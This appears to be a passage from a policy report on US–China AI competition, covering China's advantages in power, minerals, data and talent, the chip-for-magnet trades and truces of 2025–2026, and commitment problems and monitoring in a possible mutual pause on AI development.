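| Batteries | More than three-quarters of world production | Backup power and grid storage |
| Transformers | About 60% of world capacity, by industry estimates | Every connection to the grid |
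| Servers | Many parts, but Taiwanese companies assemble most AI servers | The computers that hold the chips |
| Industrial robots | 54% of new installations (2024) | Very little |

If Beijing cut off battery supplies, it would delay fewer American data centres than the planned battery capacity suggests. Batteries make up 24 GW, or 28%, of the capacity American developers planned to add in 2026, and the United States has relied heavily on Chinese cells. But Ontiveros and colleagues explain that adding more batteries does little for peak supply on most American grids. The loss would matter more at sites that use batteries to smooth sudden changes in the power their chips draw.

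Transformers are a better subject for a bargain. They change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter a building safely. Large ones for power stations now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Utilities sometimes delay a data centre's power supply, for example 500 MW from 2027 to 2029, because transformers or circuit breakers aren't available. The United States imports most of its large transformers, but Mexico and South Korea are among the main suppliers, so Beijing couldn't stop construction by refusing to sell. It could speed construction up by selling more, so transformers are more useful to China as an offer than as a threat.

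Washington might not want the offer. Brookings describes a string of discoveries of "kill switch" capabilities in US critical infrastructure. American officials attributed them to China, which denied responsibility. A Chinese transformer with remote monitoring would raise the same suspicion in Washington as an American chip does in Beijing. Simpler equipment with no network connection would be easier to trade.

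Server assembly gives Beijing less leverage. Foxconn, Quanta and other Taiwanese companies assemble most AI servers, increasingly in Mexico and the United States. China is more important for some of the parts. Innolight, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest makers of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that racks can exchange data over glass fibre. A supply interruption would quickly affect American data centres, because training needs those links to work continuously. It would also hurt the Chinese suppliers, because American AI companies are major customers.

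Optical equipment is also one of the few manufactured products that helps make up for weak chips. The CloudMatrix connects its 384 chips entirely with optical links, while Nvidia's rack relies on copper. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argue in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's advantage lies more in the whole system, including its networking, optics and software, than in the chip. Good links make up for weaker chips, but this approach requires more chips.

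Manufacturing helps China most with robots. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robots need many of the same motors, batteries and sensors as electric cars and phones, so Chinese companies can use their existing suppliers. American companies are competitive in software. Chan regards Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars and counts Google DeepMind among the best developers of AI models for robots. But Chan expects American companies to have more trouble making robots in large numbers.

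### Data

China has about 1.1 billion internet users, who use a few apps to pay, shop, message and arrange travel. Machines and cameras in its factories also produce huge amounts of data. McGuire counts data among China's strengths, but the advantage is doubtful for training frontier models.

Developers train language models on a significant share of the internet's text, as Ostrovsky explains, and most of it is open to companies in both countries. Records of a billion purchases contain a lot of information about shopping but do little to improve a model's mathematics or programming. The language of the text also favours the United States. More than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use, are in English, and only about 5% are in Chinese. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where Tencent can access it more easily than DeepSeek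 can.

The most valuable data for frontier models is increasingly made specifically for training them. Companies pay experts to write difficult problems, or have a model attempt thousands of programming tasks and train it on the attempts that work. Generating data with a model takes a lot of inference, so a shortage of chips also causes a shortage of data. Distillation partly avoids this problem, because a Chinese company that collects an American model's answers gets data produced on someone else's chips.

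Robots are an exception, because the internet contains little data on physical tasks, such as how much force it takes to pick up an egg. Chan describes laboratories, set up with help from local governments, where human operators guide robots through tasks to record training data. China's factories and low-cost hardware make this easier to do on a large scale. The advantage would matter at the frontier if physical data also improved general models, but so far the data's clearest use is in robots.

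### Talent

Skilled researchers come closest to substituting for chips. For example, DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computing and memory a language model needs. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work for each token grows as the text gets longer. DeepSeek's method compares it only with the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has adopted the method. Moonshot AI has developed a different one that allows texts of up to a million tokens at much lower cost.

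The benefit to China is smaller than the saving, however, because Chinese companies publish many of these methods. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, and a Chinese researcher finds a way to do twice as much with each unit. If only Chinese companies use it, they have the equivalent of 2 units against 10. Once American companies adopt it too, the figures are 2 and 20. The ratio is again 10 to 1, and the absolute gap has doubled from 9 units to 18.

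Researchers also need chips. Epoch AI estimates, in figures cited by Ostrovsky, that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing costs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes on experiments, many of which fail. A researcher who can run ten experiments a month will usually learn less than an equally talented one who can run a hundred. Talent can replace some chips, but researchers become less productive when chips are very scarce.

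China trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, but in 2022 many of them were working in the United States and helping it stay ahead. In a widely used count by the research group MacroPolo, 47% of the researchers with papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. American institutions employed 42% of the researchers in that count, and Chinese institutions employed 28%.

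Most of the Chinese researchers who had settled in America have stayed. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading ones at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. That is good evidence against a mass return, but we can't infer much from it about younger people, who may never go to the United States. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. Some prominent researchers have returned more recently, including Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025.

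Both governments restrict this movement. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that support the Chinese military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that Washington would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, though Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 of them. In September Trump imposed, initially for a year, a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. Beijing advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States, according to The Wall Street Journal, but it introduced a new visa for young foreign scientists that October.

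American restrictions can work against American interests. Refusing a visa to a talented Chinese researcher keeps a possible spy or competitor out of an American laboratory, but it may also send that researcher to DeepSeek. Seven of the first 11 people Meta announced for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were born in China. American companies would lose more than their Chinese rivals if such researchers stopped coming to the United States.

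### Promises about people and data

A government that promises visas can't guarantee that any particular person will use one. Researchers also differ enormously in what they contribute, so a quota of 1,000 visas might or might not bring in the people who will invent the next important method. If Beijing promised to stop discouraging travel, Washington could check whether it had withdrawn a written rule, but would have trouble finding out whether officials were still quietly phoning researchers to discourage them.

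A treaty also couldn't erase what people already know. A researcher who has spent five years at OpenAI remembers which experiments failed, and could save a new employer months of work without taking any documents. Washington could try to forbid Chinese citizens at American companies from going home, but few would then accept jobs at those companies.

Data is hard to trade for a related reason. A buyer can't judge a collection of data without examining it, and may no longer need to pay for it afterwards. An inspector also couldn't easily tell whether a country had held back the most useful part of what it promised. Privacy and security laws limit trade too. China requires government approval for many transfers of data abroad, and since April 2025 American rules have restricted sales of large quantities of sensitive personal data to China. The two governments could more easily agree to share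 narrow sets of data, such as reports of AI accidents, than the data their companies use for training.

### Offsets, leverage and applications

The Chinese advantages differ in what they could contribute to a bargain.

| Chinese advantage | Does it make up for missing chips? | Leverage over American data centres | Value in applying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Only for their inefficiency | None directly | High, once there are enough chips |
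| Minerals and magnets | No | Some, mainly through turbines and tools | High, in robots and vehicles |
| Transformers and batteries | No | Moderate, especially as an offer to sell more | High |
| Optical links and electronics | Partly, by joining slow chips together | Moderate | High |
| Data | Very little at the frontier | None | High, in factories and robots |
| Researchers | Partly, through better methods | Some, but Beijing can't recall those who have left | High |

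Of the factors in the table, only better methods can really substitute for chips in frontier training, and American companies can copy most of those methods. There is little reason to think China's power stations and factories offset the American lead in chips in the race to train the best model. They could reasonably be given much more weight in judging which economy gains most from AI, since a country needs robots, vehicles and cheap electricity to use AI outside the office.

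## What Washington and Beijing actually exchanged in 2025 and 2026

Minerals are the only Chinese advantage that has clearly won Beijing concessions on American technology. Since April 2025 the two governments have several times traded access to minerals, chips, software and universities, sometimes within weeks of restricting it.

### Magnets, software and student visas

In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. The same month, the United States banned H20 chip exports to China, and China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. At talks in Geneva in May, the two sides lowered most of the tariffs. According to the United States, China also promised to resume rare earth exports. The deal did not cover American export controls.

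Beijing granted few licences, so Washington looked for something to withhold in return. TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports that over the following weeks the Commerce Department restricted exports of chip-design software, jet engine parts, chemicals and nuclear materials, sometimes without telling agencies that normally take part in such decisions. Washington also began revoking Chinese students' visas. Officially these were security measures, and the software company Cadence received a letter saying that its sales to China posed an unacceptable risk of military use. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on television that the measures were a response to China's cut-off of magnets, and that the United States could annoy China just as much as China annoyed it. Some of the measures also hurt American exporters. Restrictions on exports of ethane, a component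 of natural gas, left tankers idle at American ports.

The two sides reached a new agreement in London in June. President Trump announced that China would supply magnets and rare earths "up front" and that what the United States would provide included student visas. Chinese customs recorded 353 tonnes of magnet exports to the United States in June, up from 46 in May. In early July Washington lifted the restrictions on chip-design software, which had lasted about five weeks.

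In exchange for the magnets, Washington therefore mostly withdrew measures it had just introduced, and American companies gained nothing they had not already had in March. Beijing came out slightly ahead because it kept its new licensing system. On visas, Washington only had to stop threatening students who were already enrolled or hoped to come. The public terms did not specify a number of visas, so Beijing had no simple way to check whether Washington had kept its promise.

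Trump had traded away a control before, in 2018, when he lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's personal request. In 2025, however, officials openly described the controls as part of their trade strategy. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, was concerned that China and other countries would now keep pushing Washington to negotiate over controls. He had no strong view on whether the new restrictions mattered for security.

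### The H20

AI chips were not up for negotiation in London, according to TTNews, and Americans who favoured strict controls were relieved. On 14 July Nvidia announced the US government had promised it licences for the H20. The next day Lutnick said Washington had told the Chinese in "the magnets deal" that these sales would resume, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025).

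The dates make it hard to tell whether the US allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets. China's magnet exports had already recovered in June, so the US may have been completing its side of an earlier deal. It may also have made a separate decision, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, that Lutnick found easier to defend as a trade. Leading members of the House committee on China from both parties questioned the decision. If it was a trade, neither government ever said how many chips were exchanged for how many tonnes of magnets.

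Beijing then showed little interest in the H20, the chip it had supposedly bargained for. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip and urged companies to avoid it. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The Busan truce

The summer's arrangement broke down that autumn. On 30 September BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. On 9 October Beijing announced its much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month and agreed to suspend both measures.

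| | What the two governments agreed in Busan |
|---|---|
| China would suspend | The October controls on rare earths, and the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March |
| China would also | Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite; end its investigations of American chip companies; buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year |
| The United States would suspend | The Affiliates Rule, and measures against Chinese shipping, for one year |
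| The United States would also | Cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and keep other tariff increases on hold |

These terms come from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), which doesn't mention AI chips or any limit on AI. A general licence covers many shipments, so exporters don't have to apply for each one. The White House said the new licences would in effect remove the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023.

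The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless officials extended the pause. Beijing's suspension was due to expire at about the same time. Each government could therefore hurt the other by doing nothing, and neither had to trust the other for longer than a year.

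Both suspensions lasted the full year. On 9 November 2026 the two governments formalised an extension to 10 January 2027, according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

China's promise to supply minerals worked less well. In May 2026 the US was still asking China to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and in September the US was still trying to restore shipments to what it called appropriate levels. By then China had made some version of this promise in Geneva, London, Busan, Beijing and Washington.

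### Licences for 879,000 chips

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions in January. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, and they could not delay any American order. Buyers had to screen the people who used the chips remotely. An American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment.

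The testing also gave Washington a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and the government charges a tariff when they arrive. A tariff is also easier to defend against the constitutional objection to Nvidia's earlier revenue share.

All these conditions applied to the companies involved, and the rule required nothing of the Chinese government on AI safety, publishing model weights or minerals. Washington had offered Beijing a better chip than the one it had linked to the magnets, and had asked only for money from the sales.

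Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Licence applications are normally confidential, but Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish them on 19 November. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that might be fronts for smuggling.

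The tables are dated 11 May 2026 and mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) explains. They include these buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
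| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

The US government was licensing chips for Alibaba and Tencent even though the Pentagon lists both among companies it alleges have Chinese military backing (CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)).

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the 879,000 approved H200s would provide roughly as much compute as all the Chinese-made AI chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. If China had bought them all, the American lead would have shrunk noticeably.

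### A buyer that refused

Chinese customs officials began turning away Nvidia's H200 chips in January. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong was "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Beijing relaxed its position a little in August. It let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own case-by-case licences, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That conflicted with the American rule, which presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips in a third country. Hong Kong fits both sets of rules because Washington treats it as part of China for export controls, while its customs system is separate from the mainland's.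 This may be why around 600,000 H200s were stored there, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, amid the Megaspeed affair and allegations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, so Beijing's import limits may not fully explain the halt. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how national security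 was changing Nvidia's market.

The $2.4 billion was a little over 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, it would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number Washington had approved by May. The American government's 25% share would be at most about $600 million. At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or one of the reported figures is wrong.

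Beijing never refused the H200 completely. It let in 10,000 at a time, which officials would have had no reason to do if they had considered the chip worthless or too dangerous to use. The pattern fits a government that wants to relieve its companies' worst shortages while leaving Huawei most of the market. Such a government would not concede much in return for permission to buy 879,000 chips.

### Three summits

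Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. None of the meetings produced an exchange of AI chips for anything.

In Beijing in May, the two governments created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion a year of American farm products in addition to soybeans. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not mention AI. It limits the Board of Trade to "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude advanced chips, so the main new forum for trade bargaining is badly suited to a deal over compute. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) finds few major new deals. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) describes Beijing as trying to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls, so it may have wanted time more than deals.

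The September summit in Washington did more on AI. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November, Fortune reports. They also agreed to strengthen crisis communication between their militaries. China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and both sides said they would keep working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists eight outcomes in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Chinese commerce officials welcomed the longer truce, saying it creates room for more talks, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

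But MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026) reports that the two sides had settled the truce extension before the leaders met, and that they made no progress on rare earths or chip restrictions. The AI channel did not depend on either issue. Each government promised to talk to the other when something went wrong, and neither had to give up an advantage to do so.

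The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Here the term covers ordinary AI as well as systems far smarter than people. The Commerce Department soon adopted the term in a rule restricting China's access to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors".

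The third meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen, lasted about an hour. It was friendly but brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)). Trump asked for more purchases from American farmers. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls and may build trust for harder subjects (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). The Board of Trade had held its first formal meeting, by video, only six days earlier.

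As of early December, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the truce was still due to end on 10 January.

### A new restriction during the truce

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. The rule requires licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and Tang reports that it makes those data centres identify their users. It also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that chips will end up in China.

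The 132-page rule gives companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to get the new licences (Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). The department issued it without the usual public consultation. Part of the policy dated from 2023, when exporters began to need licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. BIS had reminded them of this on 31 May (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026)). The requirement covered selling chips to a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia, for example, but not renting out chips that a Malaysian company owned.

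This was a harder test of the truce than the summits. In 2025 Beijing had answered the Affiliates Rule within ten days by threatening the world's supply of rare earths. This time it protested that Washington had gone against their understandings, but Xi met Trump three days after the announcement. The pause on the October 2025 mineral controls also stayed in place.

One explanation is that the published truce terms suspended particular measures but did not forbid new ones, so the rule broke no explicit promise. Beijing may also be saving its reply for the talks before 10 January, when it can threaten to let the pause lapse. If so, the truce looks less secure than its first year suggests. Either way, Washington was willing to tighten chip controls during the truce and gave Beijing nothing in return.

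### What held and what didn't

| Exchange | What Washington gave | What it received | Was it delivered? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | An end to its new restrictions on software and other goods; a promise on student visas | Magnets and rare earths | Magnets partly; software yes; visas unclear | About three months, until both sides announced new controls |
| H20, July 2025 | Licences | Perhaps some of the same magnets; later a promise of 15% of revenue | China bought very few chips | Weeks, before Chinese regulators discouraged purchases |
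| Busan, autumn 2025 | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule and shipping measures; lower tariffs | Suspension of the October mineral controls; general licences; soybean purchases | Suspensions yes; minerals only partly | One year, extended to 10 January 2027 |
| H200, from December 2025 | Licences for most of the 879,000 chips, with AMD's equivalents | A 25% tariff, but no concession from Beijing | A small share | First deliveries by July 2026; Nvidia had stopped by 17 November |
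| Beijing, May 2026 | Endorsement of "strategic stability" | Promises on minerals, aircraft and farm goods | Minerals still short in September | Farm purchases are due to run through 2028 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two more months of the truce; a shared AI incident channel | The same from Beijing; a promise to buy coal | Truce yes; coal not due until 2027 | Truce to 10 January 2027 |

The mutual suspensions held up best. They were easy to carry out because each government only had to refrain from enforcing its own rule. A chip sale also needs a manufacturer, a buyer, a laboratory and two sets of customs officials, any of whom can stop it. If one side had broken the Busan truce, the other could have restored its rule the same day.

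Promises to hold back new restrictions did better than arrangements to deliver goods, whether those goods were Chinese minerals or American chips. Beijing kept its promise to suspend the October controls but fell short on supplying minerals, which depends on officials approving licences month after month. Washington's chip licences failed in a similar way on the Chinese side. A regular swap of compute for rare earths would need deliveries in both directions, so the success of the truce is weak evidence that such a swap would work.

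The suspensions also changed less than they seem to have. The Affiliates Rule was about a month old when Trump and Xi agreed to suspend it, and China's October controls were about three weeks old, so the truce returned both countries roughly to where they had stood in September 2025. Neither country accepted the other's lasting advantage in return for keeping its own, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in SALT I. Deals like this may encourage each government to invent new restrictions, since a restriction is easy to announce and the other side may make concessions to have it suspended.

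Nobody tested a chips-for-safety deal in these two years, so we can't tell from the record whether China would accept limits on its models in exchange for compute. Such an offer is now harder to construct because Beijing can already get H200s licensed without promising anything about safety. Washington would have to take that access away again or offer something better.

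## Advantages that grow or shrink while a deal runs

The Busan truce ran for a year, which left little time for the balance between the two countries to change. A bargain over compute would have to last much longer. By the end of it, the asset one side gave up might be worth far less, or the side that accepted a limit might be strong enough to ignore it. Political scientists call the second difficulty a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both sides already know that one of them will later be strong enough to gain by breaking it.

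### Promises by a rising power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why two states would fight when both could avoid the losses of war by settling. One reason is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it may not expect an attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon considers such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

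Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when this leads to war. Let *d* be the share of the stakes that fighting destroys, and Δ the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Suppose fighting destroys a fifth of the stakes, and the rising state's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 60%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of what survives, or 56% of the original stakes. If it waits, the rising state can later insist on 48%, which is what it could then expect from a war. That leaves the declining state 52%, so it fights now. If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 50%, waiting would leave the declining state 60%, and it would not fight.

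The condition also covers conflicts short of war. Powell applies it to coups and to politicians who protect a policy from their successors, because in each case someone uses power while they still have it and loses something by doing so. Embargoes fit the same description. Washington could cut off chips while China still needs them, or Beijing could cut off magnets while American factories still need them.

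*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Under Powell's condition, even a shift in power of 50 percentage points leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than a third of the stakes. A nuclear war would probably destroy much more than that, so embargoes and sabotage seem more likely than an attack.

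Commitment is even harder when the two sides are trading a source of power, such as chips, rather than a good like soybeans. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid.

### Chips and memory to 2030

Which country is gaining on the other depends on the asset and the year. Epoch AI forecasts how much compute Huawei could produce using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

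| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

China is catching up quickly in memory, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels much of the gain. The table also leaves out the foreign memory and slower substitutes that have let Huawei's actual output reach a little under 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China's relative position might therefore get worse before it improves.

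In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch assumes that Chinese factories start two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia could produce in 2028. A five-year deal that began in 2027 could therefore start with China falling behind and end with it catching up.

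Recent reports give some reason to doubt that Chinese memory production will grow on schedule. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But only 20% to 30% of that output works, according to Hess (2026), *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. In late November, Downing (2026) still found no Chinese company making high-bandwidth memory in volume, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Processors look like less of a problem, since SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

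The American lead in total compute therefore won't shrink on its own before about 2028, but permission to buy a particular chip is a wasting advantage, one that shrinks with time whether or not anyone trades it. In December 2025 McGuire noted that Huawei planned nothing better than the H200 until its Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to launch one version of the 960 in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) puts the training version three quarters ahead of schedule, but adds that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand. Washington may therefore have only a few months before the H200 stops being better than anything China makes, although it could still allow H200 sales to Chinese companies that can't get enough of Huawei's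 chips.

Access to a particular American model loses value even faster, because Chinese developers have usually matched American models within a year. The American lead in models has lasted only because American companies keep releasing better ones.

### Power equipment and magnets

China's electricity surplus will probably keep growing until 2030, but its value in a bargain depends on the US shortage. An offer of Chinese transformers would be most useful between 2027, when the American grid's spare capacity may run out, and 2028, when on-site power should start to supply most new data centres. Other suppliers are expanding too, including Hitachi Energy, which plans to open a factory for large transformers in Virginia in 2028.

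China's hold on magnets should start to weaken at about the same time. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company planned a second magnet factory for 2028 that would raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. The United States bought about 7,000 tonnes of magnets directly from China in 2024, although it also imports many inside finished goods.

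Chinese dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia only in May 2025, and in small amounts. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60%.

Each time Beijing cuts off mineral supplies, it also weakens its future leverage, because other governments become more willing to pay for mines that would otherwise lose money. If Chinese leaders expect that leverage to fade after 2028, they have a reason to use it sooner, as Powell's condition suggests. They also have a reason to seek a long deal now, which would keep Washington paying for minerals it might otherwise buy elsewhere later.

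### Have the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking?

The best evidence for this is what happened when Huawei had to rely more on Chinese factories. According to McGuire, Huawei obtained nearly three million processors from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Rhodium Group says it used two little-known Chinese design companies as fronts. Huawei's next chip depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank each of that chip's two processors from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because too many larger ones made by SMIC would have been defective. The new chip has less total processing performance than the one it replaces.

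Some evidence suggests that the controls have also helped Huawei by giving it customers. AsiaOne credits them with making Huawei a prominent supplier, and the company has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to more than 370 customers. Epoch describes how this could improve Huawei's software. Developers who have to use its chips find faults, and Huawei fixes them, as happened earlier with Nvidia. That process has barely begun. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers, and Chinese companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

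Rhodium believes the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but warned in July 2025 that it was too early to judge the results. China had stockpiled memory, Huawei had its Taiwanese processors, and foreign companies were still servicing SMIC's machines. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips to more than 700,000, and Epoch later put it at 800,000. The memory stockpile is expected to run out this year, so output in 2027 should be a better test of what China can make alone.

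Export controls on chips probably help Huawei by giving it customers that Nvidia would otherwise have won, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how many of those customers it can supply. Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, so the limit on supply seems to matter more for now, and the controls have probably slowed Chinese chipmaking overall. The extra revenue and state support could matter more in the 2030s, when new Chinese tools might be ready. This makes chips a safer concession than tools in a bargain. Selling chips would take some customers from Huawei, if Beijing allowed it, while selling tools would remove the limit on what Huawei can produce.

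### Gan's shrinking response window

The commitment problem can arise even if both countries stop improving their models. Gan shows this with a leader and a follower that agree to pause. In a simplified version of his model, the follower's speed before the pause is

*a* + δ*G*

where *a* is progress from its own research, *G* is the gap in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower catches up in

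ln(1 + *u*) / δ months,

where *u* is δ*G*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. With Gan's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, *u* is about 3.9, so about 80% of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as compute grows, and diffusion initially accounts for 81% of its progress. The 12 months are an assumed input to the model. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the other figures to fit.

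Suppose both countries pause, but the follower secretly carries on. The leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The time available is the response window, which Gan counts from the start of the cheating, so slow detection leaves less time to restart.

During the pause, both countries keep building data centres for customers and safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. By month 24, a follower therefore has four times the research capacity it had at the start. If it starts cheating then, it can close the same gap with the leader's models faster, so the window is shorter.

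Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within that window. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for an open race. If cheating is caught in time, both countries return to an open race. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 2.5, the same as from complying, so any higher chance deters it. A shorter window requires more monitoring to reach 32%, and both countries have to pay for it.

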